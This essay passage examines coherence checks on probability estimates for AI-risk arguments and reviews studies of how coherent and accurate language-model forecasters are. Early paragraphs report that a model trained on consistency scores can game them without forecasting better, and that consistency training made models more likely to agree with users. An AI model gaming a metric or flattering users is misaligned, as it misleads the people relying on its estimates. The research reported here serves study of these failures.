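Developers can train language models on a test, so models can fit their answers to it in ways that people can't. Even without training, a model's coherence depends on how much of the test it sees at once. GPT-OSS-120B was almost fully coherent when it saw all fourteen of Andrews and Sarkar's questions together. It also became more coherent when each query contained just an event and its complement, but less coherent when the paired events were less closely related. Andrews and Sarkar suggest that models may be capable of more coherent forecasts if induced to reason across related events. But the model may only have made the numbers in front of it agree, and the fall in arbitrage profit fits both explanations.

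Training makes the problem worse through Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Paleka and colleagues found that the more consistent forecasters they tested also tended to be more accurate, but nobody had trained those forecasters to pass the checks. When the researchers built a forecaster that automatically repaired its own answers, it became more consistent on the checks used for the repairs, but not reliably more accurate. They concluded that a forecaster can do well on consistency without getting better at forecasting, and that a model that learns from a consistency score could have "Goodharted" it.

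A developer who trains a model to get low violation scores rewards every way of getting them. A better understanding of the world is one way, but it is probably harder to learn than the coin-tossing rule above. Yuan and colleagues found a milder case of the same problem without any training on the score. A language model reconciled related forecasts, which removed every violation but made the Brier score about 4% worse.

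Advocates of training for consistency share some of this concern. Pres and colleagues, who want consistency training to run alongside ordinary training, cite experiments in which it made models more likely to agree with their users. Andrews lists "Coherence is not enough" as the first limitation of his proposal, because the probabilities that fit a coherent model's answers could be arbitrary. He does not recommend using his penalties as the only goal of training.

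One defence is to use held-out checks, where the developer trains on some rules and tests on others. Paleka and colleagues tested their repaired forecaster this way and found that repairs based on one check didn't reliably improve its results on the rest. Similarly, a person who has published a map could answer questions that were not on it, such as how likely a catastrophe is if the first premise is false.

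This defence is weak because all the rules follow from the same three axioms. A model that learns to recognise conjunctions and multiply probabilities will pass many rules it never saw in training, whether or not its basic credences are accurate. So a held-out rule is a much weaker test than a held-out outcome.

Choosing questions adversarially, which Andrews also recommends, goes further. Paleka and colleagues propose a second agent that writes checks the forecaster is likely to fail. As a less demanding alternative, they suggest drawing a few checks at random for each question, so that the forecaster can't prepare for particular ones.

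An AI risk estimator could borrow both ideas by asking a critic to write a hundred questions related to the map, perhaps with a language model's help, and then answering twenty chosen at random. The estimator could easily tune six premises to fit one conclusion, but not to fit a hundred unseen questions. The dogmatist would still pass, however clever the questions, if they had a complete story and kept to it.

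### Whether incoherence costs people anything

In the sceptical arguments so far, incoherence is still a fault, even if its absence proves little. Arkes and colleagues question whether incoherence does people much harm. Psychologists have shown many times that people break rules of coherence, and have often assumed that this leaves them worse off. Arkes and colleagues searched the literature for evidence that it does.

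| Kind of incoherence | Publications found | Evidence of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A | 107 | No case of a person whom others exploited repeatedly |
| Preferences that reverse when the question changes form | 1,036 | Four studies tested for a cost, and people's reversals or losses fell quickly |
| Changing a choice between two options when a third appears | 200 | No demonstrated cost |

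In one of the four studies, by Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, experimenters traded against people whose preferences reversed. The rate of reversals fell from 33% at first to below 5% after nine rounds. Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Respondents named ten studies, of which only one warranted a closer look. In that study, people placed imaginary bets that treated a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts.

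Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) studied probabilities rather than preferences, which brings their work closer to argument maps. They asked 125 academics, almost all economists, about screening for prostate cancer. They tested whether each person's estimates obeyed Bayes' rule, which follows from the definition of conditional credence, and compared the estimates with the medical evidence. Arkes and colleagues report that the correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero and that the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. The men's beliefs also did not explain whether they had taken the test. Berg and colleagues suggest that consistency may matter relatively little where a decision rewards accuracy.

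Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence that incoherence does harm is not evidence that it is harmless. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or may have found none and not published. Most of the literature that Arkes and colleagues searched concerns preferences, so it provides little evidence about credences, and the prostate study is one result on one topic.

The trading experiments are even less reassuring for someone estimating AI risk, because participants became coherent by losing money over several rounds and noticing. Nobody trades against someone who writes an argument map, and the writer can't learn from repeated human extinctions. An automated check could replace the trader by showing the writer the guaranteed loss, but the writer might respond with any of the four repairs.

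Arkes and colleagues think coherence is valuable where it serves some further goal, such as fairness in court. In an experiment with DNA evidence, 45% of professional jurists found a defendant guilty when they read the statistics as conditional probabilities, but 32% did when they read the same statistics as frequencies. A defendant's fate should not depend on which format an expert uses. Similarly, a government that acts on a 10% risk estimate has reason to care if the estimate would have been 16% had its advisers asked about the premises first.

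As a general standard, they would judge people by how well their beliefs and choices work in the world, for example by their health, wealth or accuracy of predictions. That is a better test than coherence for most decisions, but the result would come too late to be useful for an estimate of whether AI will destroy humanity by 2070.

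## The view that the argument needs checking more than its numbers

If a map of an AI risk argument leaves out the possibility that governments would shut down a dangerous system, its estimate for the conclusion will be too high, even if all its credences fit a single probability distribution. Critics who worry about such cases want reviewers to examine an argument's premises and links before testing its numbers. Their best-known complaint is about arguments with many premises.

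### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%. The Arbital reference-site entry *Multiple stage fallacy* reports that Trump had passed four stages by late March 2016. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

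The nomination doesn't prove that 2% was too low, because unlikely things happen. The 25% is harder to defend, because a candidate who had already won four stages was much stronger than the one Silver pictured in August. Silver's credences for the last two stages should have allowed for that.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues against reasoning by multiplying credences with the chain rule. The rule itself is correct, so any fault must lie in the credences people multiply or in how they interpret the product.

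One fault is that people avoid credences close to 1. When an argument has six premises, slightly lowering the credence in each greatly reduces their product.

| Credence in each of six premises | Product |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 0.74 |

If an argument has six premises, giving each 0.8 where 0.9 would be right roughly halves the estimate. Dividing the argument further lowers it more, since twelve premises at 0.8 give only 0.07. Yudkowsky points out that an author can make almost anything look improbable this way, even while asking readers for their own numbers. According to Arbital, people who have read about overconfidence are especially vulnerable, because 90% sounds rash to them.

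Silver conditioned too little on the earlier stages. Suppose that six premises about AI all depend partly on whether AI systems are hard to control, and that someone thinks there is a 0.5 probability that they are. The premises are otherwise independent. Each has a probability of 0.95 if control is hard and 0.65 if it is easy, so its overall probability is 0.8. Multiplying the six overall probabilities together gives 0.26. But if the first five premises are true, control is probably hard, and the probability of the sixth rises to about 0.91. The probability that all six are true is 0.5 × 0.95⁶ + 0.5 × 0.65⁶, or about 0.41.

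A coherence check accepts a credence of 0.8 in each of six premises and 0.26 in their conjunction, because some probability distribution fits them. It would detect the error if the map also included the claim that control is hard, with a probability of 0.5. Given that claim, each premise has an uncertainty of 0.05, so by Adams's bound all six are true with a probability of at least 0.7. The overall probability of the conjunction is then at least 0.35, so the check would reject 0.26.

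The product can also be too low because the conclusion may be true even when a premise is false. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates beforehand to avoid one. If the probabilities of six premises multiply to 0.26, and the conclusion has a 10% chance of being true when at least one premise is false, its probability is 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.10, or about 0.33.

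Yudkowsky concludes that multiplying stages is "a doomed methodology" and says he has never used it. But an author who lists separate routes to an outcome instead of successive stages can make the opposite error. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* is named for this error. If twenty mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe each deserve a probability of 1%, an author who is reluctant to go below 3% for any of them will arrive at a total of 60% instead of 20%.

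### Carlsmith's reply

In the discussion of his draft report, Carlsmith agreed that his six premises raised questions about multiple-stage errors. He didn't think the solution was to stop dividing claims, because an undivided claim can hide how much it requires. Someone who gives a 30% probability to a power-seeking catastrophe by 2070 may not notice that, if it takes six steps, each must have a probability of about 82% given the ones before. Those probabilities may be reasonable, but writing them down lets other people argue with them. A forecaster in the same discussion added that good forecasters often divide questions like this, and that in geopolitics doing so corrects a tendency to overestimate the chance that something happens.

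Carlsmith responded to the concern about omitted routes by saying that his premises covered most of his own credence in the conclusion. He also restated the argument with three premises and again got about 5%. The match only weakly supports the original figure, because he chose both sets of credences and could see both totals.

Carlsmith also doubted that people who disagreed with his total would accept his credences in the premises and object only to the method. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, is a good test of this. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he put 85%, 95% and 95% on the three premises, which multiply to 77%, about fifteen times Carlsmith's total. Soares thought even this a bit low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because a catastrophe might not satisfy all three premises. Because both men multiplied, the method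 can't explain most of the difference between their totals, and Soares himself took it as a sign that they disagreed about AI.

### How the structure moves the answer

Carlsmith arranged his premises in a single chain. A model posted on the Effective Altruism Forum instead uses a Bayesian network of eleven claims, so that one claim can affect several others. For instance, whether anyone has a workable design for AGI affects whether the system has misaligned goals, can escape human control and has the power to cause a catastrophe. The model takes a range of values for most inputs and was run 10,000 times for each date. The average probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI was 1.68% by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100. The 2070 figure rose to 5.32% on the assumption that someone has built an AGI.

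The new model differs from Carlsmith's simple chain in its premises as well as its links, so its low estimate doesn't by itself mean that the chain exaggerated the risk. Without the ranges, the model's central values give about 1.6% for 2070, and changing a few of them shows why the estimate is low.

| Version of the model | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Central values | 1.6% |
| Incentive to build stays at 80% when developers recognise the danger | 2.9% |
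| Probability that an AI system would have enough access to cause a catastrophe rises from 20% to 50% | 3.9% |
| Both changes | 7.3% |
| Overall probabilities of the claims multiplied as if independent | 0.5% |

In the original model, the probability of an incentive to build a system falls from 80% to 1% if developers can see that it has misaligned goals and could escape control. This link is plausible, and Carlsmith's chain does not represent it separately. The 20% is a premise about the world around the AI, such as how closely computer networks connect it to power stations and supply chains. The model's answer depends heavily on this number, but the author considered it uncertain, allowed for values up to about 50% and recommended more research on it.

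The last row shows the effect of ignoring the shared causes. A workable design makes several of the dangerous properties likely together, so multiplying their overall probabilities understates the risk by about two-thirds. Only that row would fail a check against the network's other numbers. The first four rows are all coherent, though the highest figure is more than four times the lowest.

A map can also neglect a whole side of its subject. One member of the AI Safety Camp project complained that a version of the team's tree had about a dozen claims on what an AI system could do and only two on the environment in which it would do harm. The member argued that danger depends on both, since thousands of ordinary bots might together do great damage in a fragile economy even if none is dangerous alone. Many of the claims were also about definitions, such as whether an AI system's indifference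 to people counts as misalignment. A credence in such a claim reflects a choice of words, so no evidence about AI could correct it.

The member proposes asking instead whether AI makes dangerous conditions worsen faster, and whether they worsen faster than people can correct them. The member's formula for doom multiplies three probabilities: that the conditions can change, that AI is powerful enough to change them, and that correction can't keep up. The formula doesn't condition any of these on the others, although an AI powerful enough to change the conditions would probably also be harder to correct. Anyone who applies the formula literally risks repeating Silver's mistake.

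### What a direct estimate can reveal

No calculation can find a claim that nobody entered in the map. But a person's direct estimate of the conclusion's probability may take the missing claim into account, and then a gap between that estimate and the one calculated from the map's claims is a clue that the map is incomplete.

If the direct estimate is lower, the map may lack a necessary premise. Suppose the probabilities of three premises multiply to 0.51, the map treats the premises as entailing catastrophe, and the author's direct estimate of catastrophe is 0.20. The check reports a conflict. The author can keep all the numbers only by accepting that the premises do not guarantee catastrophe and that its probability, given all three, is at most 0.20/0.51, or about 39%. Asking what would prevent catastrophe in the remaining cases may reveal the missing premise, for example that nobody shuts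 the system down in time.

A direct estimate above the decomposed one, like Kokotajlo's, may mean that the argument omits a route to the conclusion or that the credences in its premises are too low. Asking how likely the conclusion is if at least one premise is false can help separate these explanations. Suppose the premises multiply to 0.26 and the direct estimate is 0.40. Omitted routes can explain the whole gap only if the answer is about 19%. If the author says 5%, the law of total probability gives 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.05, or about 0.30. The remaining 0.10 needs another explanation, perhaps that the credences in the premises are too low.

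The health economist Froolow collected both kinds of estimate for *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation. Its survey asked 42 people about a version of Carlsmith's argument that assumes someone builds AGI. For omitted routes to explain the gap, catastrophe would need to have the probability shown in the last column below even when a premise is false.

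| Respondents | Product of average credences in premises | Average direct estimate | Required chance with a false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 42 | 18.7% | 23.2% | 5.5% |
| 14 who called themselves experts | 29.6% | 39.1% | 13.5% |

Froolow regarded the estimates as roughly consistent, but both gaps are in the direction that Yudkowsky's argument predicts. Neither gap proves that anyone forgot a route or set a credence too low, because group averages, like the superforecasters' medians, can show such a gap even if every respondent is coherent.

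### Distributions over the premises

The survey's main purpose was to study how much people's credences in each premise varied. Froolow borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had applied in 2018 to the puzzle of why humans see no alien civilisations. A program picked a random respondent's answer for each premise, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of all the products was 1.6%.

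Low products are common because one low answer is enough to make the product low. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1%, and a sixth answer can't raise that product even if it is 100%. Froolow concludes that the risk is probably below 3%.

In the discussion of the essay, Froolow defended this way of thinking with the example of a buyer who thinks a house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder tells her that the chance is 50% if an electrician named Smith did the wiring, and 1% if someone else did. She should find out who did it, because the two kinds of house call for different precautions.

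A commenter replied that it was unclear what "risk" meant here. It makes sense to be unsure of a coin's chance of landing heads, because the coin may have a physical bias. It is less clear that a house fire or an AI catastrophe has a fixed chance of happening. If there is no fixed chance, what the buyer learns about Smith is just more evidence, and she should average over the possibilities to get a single credence.

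The house example gives a good reason to look at the distribution, but it doesn't justify replacing the buyer's 10% with a lower number. Her credence is 10% only if she thinks there is about an 18% chance that Smith did the wiring. The geometric mean of the two risks, weighted by about 18% and 82%, is about 2%. If she adopted 2% as her credence in a fire, she would violate the law of total probability. If she sold fire insurance at that price, she would expect to lose 8 cents on every dollar of cover.

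The same applies to the 1.6%. The program draws each answer independently, so the ordinary average of the products should be close to the product of the average answers, 18.7%. Froolow accepts that people could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds, and cares more about the shape of the distribution.

That shape has its own problem, because the program combines one person's answer on alignment with another's on disempowerment. In a survey of two people, one might have a credence of 0.9 in each of the six premises and the other 0.3. Multiplying each person's own credences gives 0.53 and 0.0007, which average 0.27. Mixing their answers at random gives products that average 0.6⁶, or about 0.05, and most of the mixtures represent a view that neither person holds. Froolow lists correlated premises among the method's main weaknesses and tried a repair, but left the problem to someone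 better at statistics.

### Estimates that are not single probabilities

Lohn (2026) goes further in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and argues that probability is often the wrong tool for this subject. Lohn distinguishes randomness from ignorance. Suppose someone has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. Based on the sides she has seen, the probability of rolling a star might be 1/3. But she has evidence for a star on only one of the six sides, and evidence against it on two. Lohn calls the 1/6 her belief in a star. The plausibility of a star is 1 minus the 2/6 that counts against it, or 4/6.

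Lohn proposes describing AI risk with three numbers that sum to 1: certainty that catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C and plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates probability as C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance, so very different states of knowledge can have the same probability.

| C, N, I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
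| 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.001, 0.003, 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |
| 0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998 | 0.0005 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |
| 0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |

The last two rows use the probabilities of two groups in a study of disagreement about AI risk, 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics. Lohn chose the triplets to show that the groups could have the same belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. The study did not collect the numbers in the triplets, and Lohn thinks the groups' stated reasons suggest that their beliefs did differ.

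Asking about ignorance also changes the result of combining experts' beliefs. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32, because each adds a reason to expect catastrophe and neither gives a reason against it. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of only 0.042. Yager's rule gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32, because it counts the experts' conflict as ignorance.

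Lohn therefore recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not. These questions take little effort to ask, and the answers would help readers interpret a figure like 25%. However, Lohn acknowledges that no rule for combining evidence suits every case, that some rules produce paradoxical results, and that experts' answers about the strength of evidence deserve as much scepticism as their probabilities.

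The formula for turning the triplets back into probabilities can also create incoherence. Suppose someone's evidence gives 0.2 to no catastrophe, 0.1 to a catastrophe from one AI system, 0.1 to a catastrophe from several, and 0.4 to a catastrophe of one kind or the other, with 0.2 left as ignorance. For catastrophe of any kind, C is 0.6 and N is 0.2, so the formula gives 0.75. For each particular kind, C is 0.1 and N is 0.3, so it gives 0.25. The two kinds are mutually exclusive and cover every catastrophe, but their probabilities add up to 0.5 instead of 0.75. A checker should test the original numbers, because the conversion causes the conflict.

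If a person gives intervals instead of single credences, the basic test is whether at least one probability distribution lies within all of them. Statisticians call passing this test "avoiding sure loss". The lower end of an interval is the most the person would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true, and the upper end is the least they would sell that bet for.

Suppose she puts the probability of A between 0.7 and 0.9, and that of D given A between 0.5 and 0.6. The probability of "A and D" must then be between 0.35 and 0.54. If she puts it between 0.2 and 0.3, a bookmaker can buy a bet on "A and D" from her for 30 cents, sell her the equivalent bets on A and on D given A for 35 cents, and keep 5 cents whatever happens. An interval from 0.3 to 0.4 avoids sure loss but is too wide, because her other answers imply a probability of at least 0.35. A linear program can detect both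 the sure loss and the unnecessary width.

Someone who puts every claim between 0 and 1 can't fail this test, even if the map leaves out half the argument.

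## Whether incoherent answers are less accurate

For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a better total Brier score however the events turn out, but the guaranteed improvement may be tiny. Only experiments can show whether incoherent answers are less accurate in practice. Researchers ask language models about events whose outcomes can be looked up, then compare how incoherent the answers are with how wrong they are. Some experiments compare different models, which would help a reader choose between two estimators, and others compare one model's answers to different questions, which would help decide which parts of an argument map to distrust.

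### Correlations among the models of 2024

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight language models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1. The forecasters answered 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 questions generated from news articles, all of which resolved in the spring and summer of 2024, after the models' training data ended. For each check, they calculated the correlation across forecasters between the average violation and the average Brier score. They left out any forecaster that did worse than answering 50% every time, because forecasters that are bad at everything would have inflated the correlation.

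The table gives some results for the arbitrage metric. A positive number means forecasters with larger violations also had worse Brier scores.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

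On both sets of questions, forecasters that did better on Cond and CondCond, which apply the chain rule, tended to be more accurate. ExpEvidence also uses conditional credences, but its correlations with this metric were weak. Forecasters that did better on Negation tended to be more accurate on one set, but on the other, those that broke the rule most were slightly more accurate. One possible reason is that a forecaster can pass Negation by staying near 50%, which makes it less accurate on questions with a clear answer. To pass Cond, its credence that two events both happen has to match its credence in the first multiplied by its credence in the second given the first.

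The highest correlation, 0.92, is the best of forty (ten checks, two sets of questions and two metrics), so luck probably contributed to it. But the correlation for Cond was at least 0.69 for every combination of question set and metric. Other checks were less stable. On the questions from forecasting sites, the correlation for ExpEvidence was 0.20 with the arbitrage metric and 0.77 with the frequentist one.

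Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few forecasters. With ten, for example, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be unlikely to arise by chance. They also point out that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which would produce a correlation even if neither quality affected the other. When they correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, they got 0.55 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 on those from news articles. Cond correlated more strongly with the Brier scores on both sets, so it may measure something beyond general ability, but they tested too few models to be sure. These models are now two years old, and the newer evidence comes from different tasks.

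### Fifteen models and the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They picked 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they gave a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, but not its name, and asked for the probabilities of fourteen events defined by the next day's return.

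Mean arbitrage profit varied roughly a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while mean Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two measures.

The Brier scores are close together partly because nobody can predict the next day's return well. If returns followed a normal distribution centred on zero, a forecaster who knew only this would score about 0.205 on these fourteen events. Most of that is unavoidable error, which all the models share. Incoherence can be zero even when a model has no information about the stock, so it separates models more easily. Among the 105 pairs formed by the fifteen models, the difference in arbitrage profit was statistically clear in 101, and the difference in Brier score in 32.

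Part of the correlation follows from arithmetic. A profit of 0.199 means that at least one of the fourteen credences would have to change by that much to make the set coherent. By the theorem on Brier scores, moving to the nearest coherent set would improve the total Brier score by at least 0.199², or about 0.04, which is roughly 0.003 per event. That is a noticeable share of the 0.019 gap between the best and worst models. At GPT-OSS-120B's level of incoherence, the guaranteed improvement is too small to matter.

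Memory could also contribute, since a model that had memorised the outcomes would be both accurate and coherent. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that the training data of several models may extend past the dates in the test, though GPT-OSS-120B came out before the test period.

The study is good evidence that more coherent models tend to be more accurate on this task, at least among current models. But a hundredfold difference in incoherence went with only a small difference in accuracy, so the study isn't evidence that incoherence usually reduces accuracy by much. Andrews and Sarkar also note that their results come from a single subject and may not hold in others.

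### Linked events and irrelevant remarks

A model's incoherence depends on what it has to forecast and on what else is in the prompt. Andrews and Sarkar examined this with GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model they tested.

Adding questions about two stocks moving together, such as "A falls sharply and B rises slightly", raised the arbitrage profit by an average of 0.0024, which is more than the model's entire score in the main test. Adding questions can never lower the profit, so a second comparison used eight events in every set. In the linked sets, four of the events paired one range for one stock with each of the four ranges for the other, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that one range. In the dispersed sets, the four joint events came from different ranges, and their probabilities did not have to add up to any particular total. The linked sets were still more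 incoherent than the dispersed sets, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for one stock over two days.

The claims in an argument map bear on one another by design, so a model that looks coherent on loosely related questions may do worse on a map.

Remarks that should make no difference also affected coherence. The researchers tested seven short notes from the person asking, and most increased incoherence, some by about ten times. The largest increases came from a note that admitted ignorance but gave a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%, and from one that said "I'm feeling really optimistic about this". A mention of having had coffee that morning also had a statistically clear effect.

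Incoherence rose a little when the prompt named the company, and a lot when it included a recent headline about the company or instructions for making the forecast. It fell when the prompt listed how often past returns had landed in each range. These experiments measured only coherence, and a headline might improve a forecast of tomorrow's return even while making the fourteen answers less coherent.

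When a map's credences come from a language model, the text around each question needs as much care as the question. If the prompt includes the author's opinion of AI risk, a check may fail because that opinion influenced the answers rather than because of any confusion about the argument.

### Seven models on the law of total probability

In a study dated October 2026, Potash used invented situations in which the correct probability can be calculated exactly, so luck in how events turn out doesn't affect the measure of accuracy. In one situation, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. The prompt gives each source's track record and specifies that careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. In separate sessions, the model estimates the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one source, the *Vigoum Gazette*, is careful,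 and the probabilities of closure if the *Gazette* is careful and if it is careless.

The correct probabilities are 0.258 that the *Gazette* is careful, 0.114 for closure if it is, 0.374 for closure if it isn't, and 0.307 for closure overall. These obey the law of total probability, since 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, but a model's answers may not. Potash measures the gap between the model's direct and decomposed estimates in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%.

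| Model | Average gap | Persistent incoherence | Rewording noise | Average error of direct estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

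Again, the more coherent models were usually more accurate. The rank correlation between average gap and average error in this table is about 0.85, but it is based on only seven models.

The comparison within each model is more useful to someone reading a single map. Each model's answers included 130 tests of the law of total probability, and in all seven models larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct estimate. The rank correlations ranged from 0.40 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol. For Gemini, the average error was 0.41 where the gap was at most 0.1, and 1.68 where it was above 0.5. If the true probability were 50%, an overestimate of 0.41 would give 60%, and an overestimate of 1.68 would give 84%.

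Potash points out that some of this relation is mechanical, because two estimates can't be far apart unless at least one is far from the truth. If a model's direct and decomposed estimates had independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size, and all questions were equally hard, the rank correlation between the gap and the direct estimate's error would still be about 0.37. Errors that the two estimates share, such as reading "usually" as too high a probability, would lower it. The measured correlations are all higher than 0.37, so a large gap probably does indicate a harder question to some extent, but the excess is small for the weakest models.

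A large gap also doesn't indicate which estimate is less accurate. When a model's gap was above 0.5, its decomposed estimate was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini, 38% for DeepSeek and 28% for Claude Haiku. Across all questions, no model's decomposed estimate was closer more than half the time.

In one item, DeepSeek's incoherent answers exposed a clear mistake. A table listed how well 300 batteries had kept their capacity after slow or fast charging, and most of the slow-charged ones came from the better production line. DeepSeek had to estimate how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly regardless of its production line. It answered 67.35%, which is the success rate among the batteries that had been charged slowly. Its answers about each production line were exactly right and implied 60.5%. Someone who compared the two figures would have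 found the error without knowing the correct answer.

More reasoning didn't make the models more coherent. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 tokens of reasoning per answer and DeepSeek about 16,900. When a model was given three wordings of the same question, the one it reasoned about longest was neither more nor less likely to produce a large gap.

### Noise and persistent incoherence

A gap between two estimates may mean that the model's answers conflict however the questions are worded, or only that they change with the wording. To tell which, Potash asked some questions in three ways, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If a model's gaps for the three wordings are +0.3, −0.3 and 0, they average zero, and its answers are merely unstable. If the gaps are +0.2, +0.3 and +0.4, the answers conflict in the same direction under all three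 wordings.

An average of three noisy numbers is rarely exactly zero, so the calculation has to correct for chance:

persistent incoherence² = (average of the squared three-wording means) − (noise variance) / 3

The noise variance is how much the gap varies between wordings of the same question. Dividing it by three gives the variance that remains in an average over three wordings. A coherent model then scores about zero, however noisy it is.

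GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same average gap, 0.26, and nearly the same noise. After the correction, however, GLM's persistent incoherence is 0.11, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and Gemini's is 0.28. Asking again in different words would bring GLM's two estimates closer together but leave Gemini's apart. Persistent incoherence was statistically clear in Gemini, Claude Haiku, DeepSeek and, at a much lower level, GPT-6.1 Sol.

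The incoherence also varied from question to question and did not shift every answer in the same direction. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most questions and far off on a few. No fixed correction, such as lowering all of a model's direct estimates by a tenth, could remove these errors.

Repeating a question in the same words is a weaker test than rewording it. GPT-OSS-120B nearly always gives the same answer to an identical prompt, but its answers may still change when someone rewords the question. To find out whether a conflict on a map is real, a checker should therefore reword both sides of it, which takes a few extra queries.

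This is the most informative design so far, but it comes from a single author and uses a small sample. The estimates of persistent incoherence are based on 83 cases from 57 items and are very uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5's estimate is 0.00, but the true value could be as high as 0.14. Claude Opus had only four gaps above 0.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had only two, too few to say much about their large errors. The models also ran at different reasoning settings, partly to save money.

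### Easy checks and hard ones

Some studies find that models are nearly consistent, and others find that they fail constantly. Much of the difference comes from which checks the studies use. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) present Prophet Arena, a benchmark that asks models about events on the prediction market Kalshi. They conclude from a set of 100 events that most models correctly handle markets where only one outcome can happen, or where one outcome includes another, and they describe this ability as largely mature.

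Prophet Arena makes coherence easier for models by giving them all of an event's markets, which shows which outcomes compete, along with current market prices. Traders profit from correcting incoherent prices, so a model whose forecasts stay close to those prices will be roughly coherent too. Consistency on simple structures had become common, but the best models were not clearly more accurate than the market. The five models that Yang and colleagues feature had Brier scores from 0.184 to 0.219, and the market prices scored 0.187.

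*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested five models on two kinds of coherence check. The models failed at most 10% of 50 tests of whether a conjunction was less probable than one of its parts, but 27% to 47% of 96 tests in which the evidence for an outcome grew stronger over four steps and the probability should have risen or fallen accordingly. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that training after the initial phase corrects one-step rules more readily than reasoning over several steps.

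Another, simpler explanation is that each answer has several chances to fail. Four steps of evidence contain three comparisons, and if a reversal in any of them counts as a failure, a 10% chance of error in each gives a 27% failure rate overall. The rule is also less strict than the conjunction rule, because the axioms require a probability to rise with new evidence only if that evidence favours the claim, and whether it does is a judgement about the world.

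Checks that require an exact sum are harder to pass than checks that set only a limit. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model, exceeded the arbitrage threshold of Paleka and colleagues in 24% of the And groups from forecasting sites and 27% of the Consequence groups, both of which allow a range of answers. It exceeded the threshold in 58% of the negation groups and 65% of the AndOr groups, which allow only one total. A model's answers can fall within a limit by chance, but they will rarely add up to an exact total unless they are connected.

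Coherence also doesn't carry over well from one subject to another. Cho and Koshiyama asked sixteen models for the probability of success and of failure in 60 everyday situations, such as passing an exam. GPT-OSS-120B's two answers added up to about 106% on average. Measured as arbitrage profit, this excess is at least 0.03 for a single pair of claims, about fifteen times the model's score on fourteen claims about stock returns. When the prompt stated the true rate, all the models repeated it and the excess vanished.

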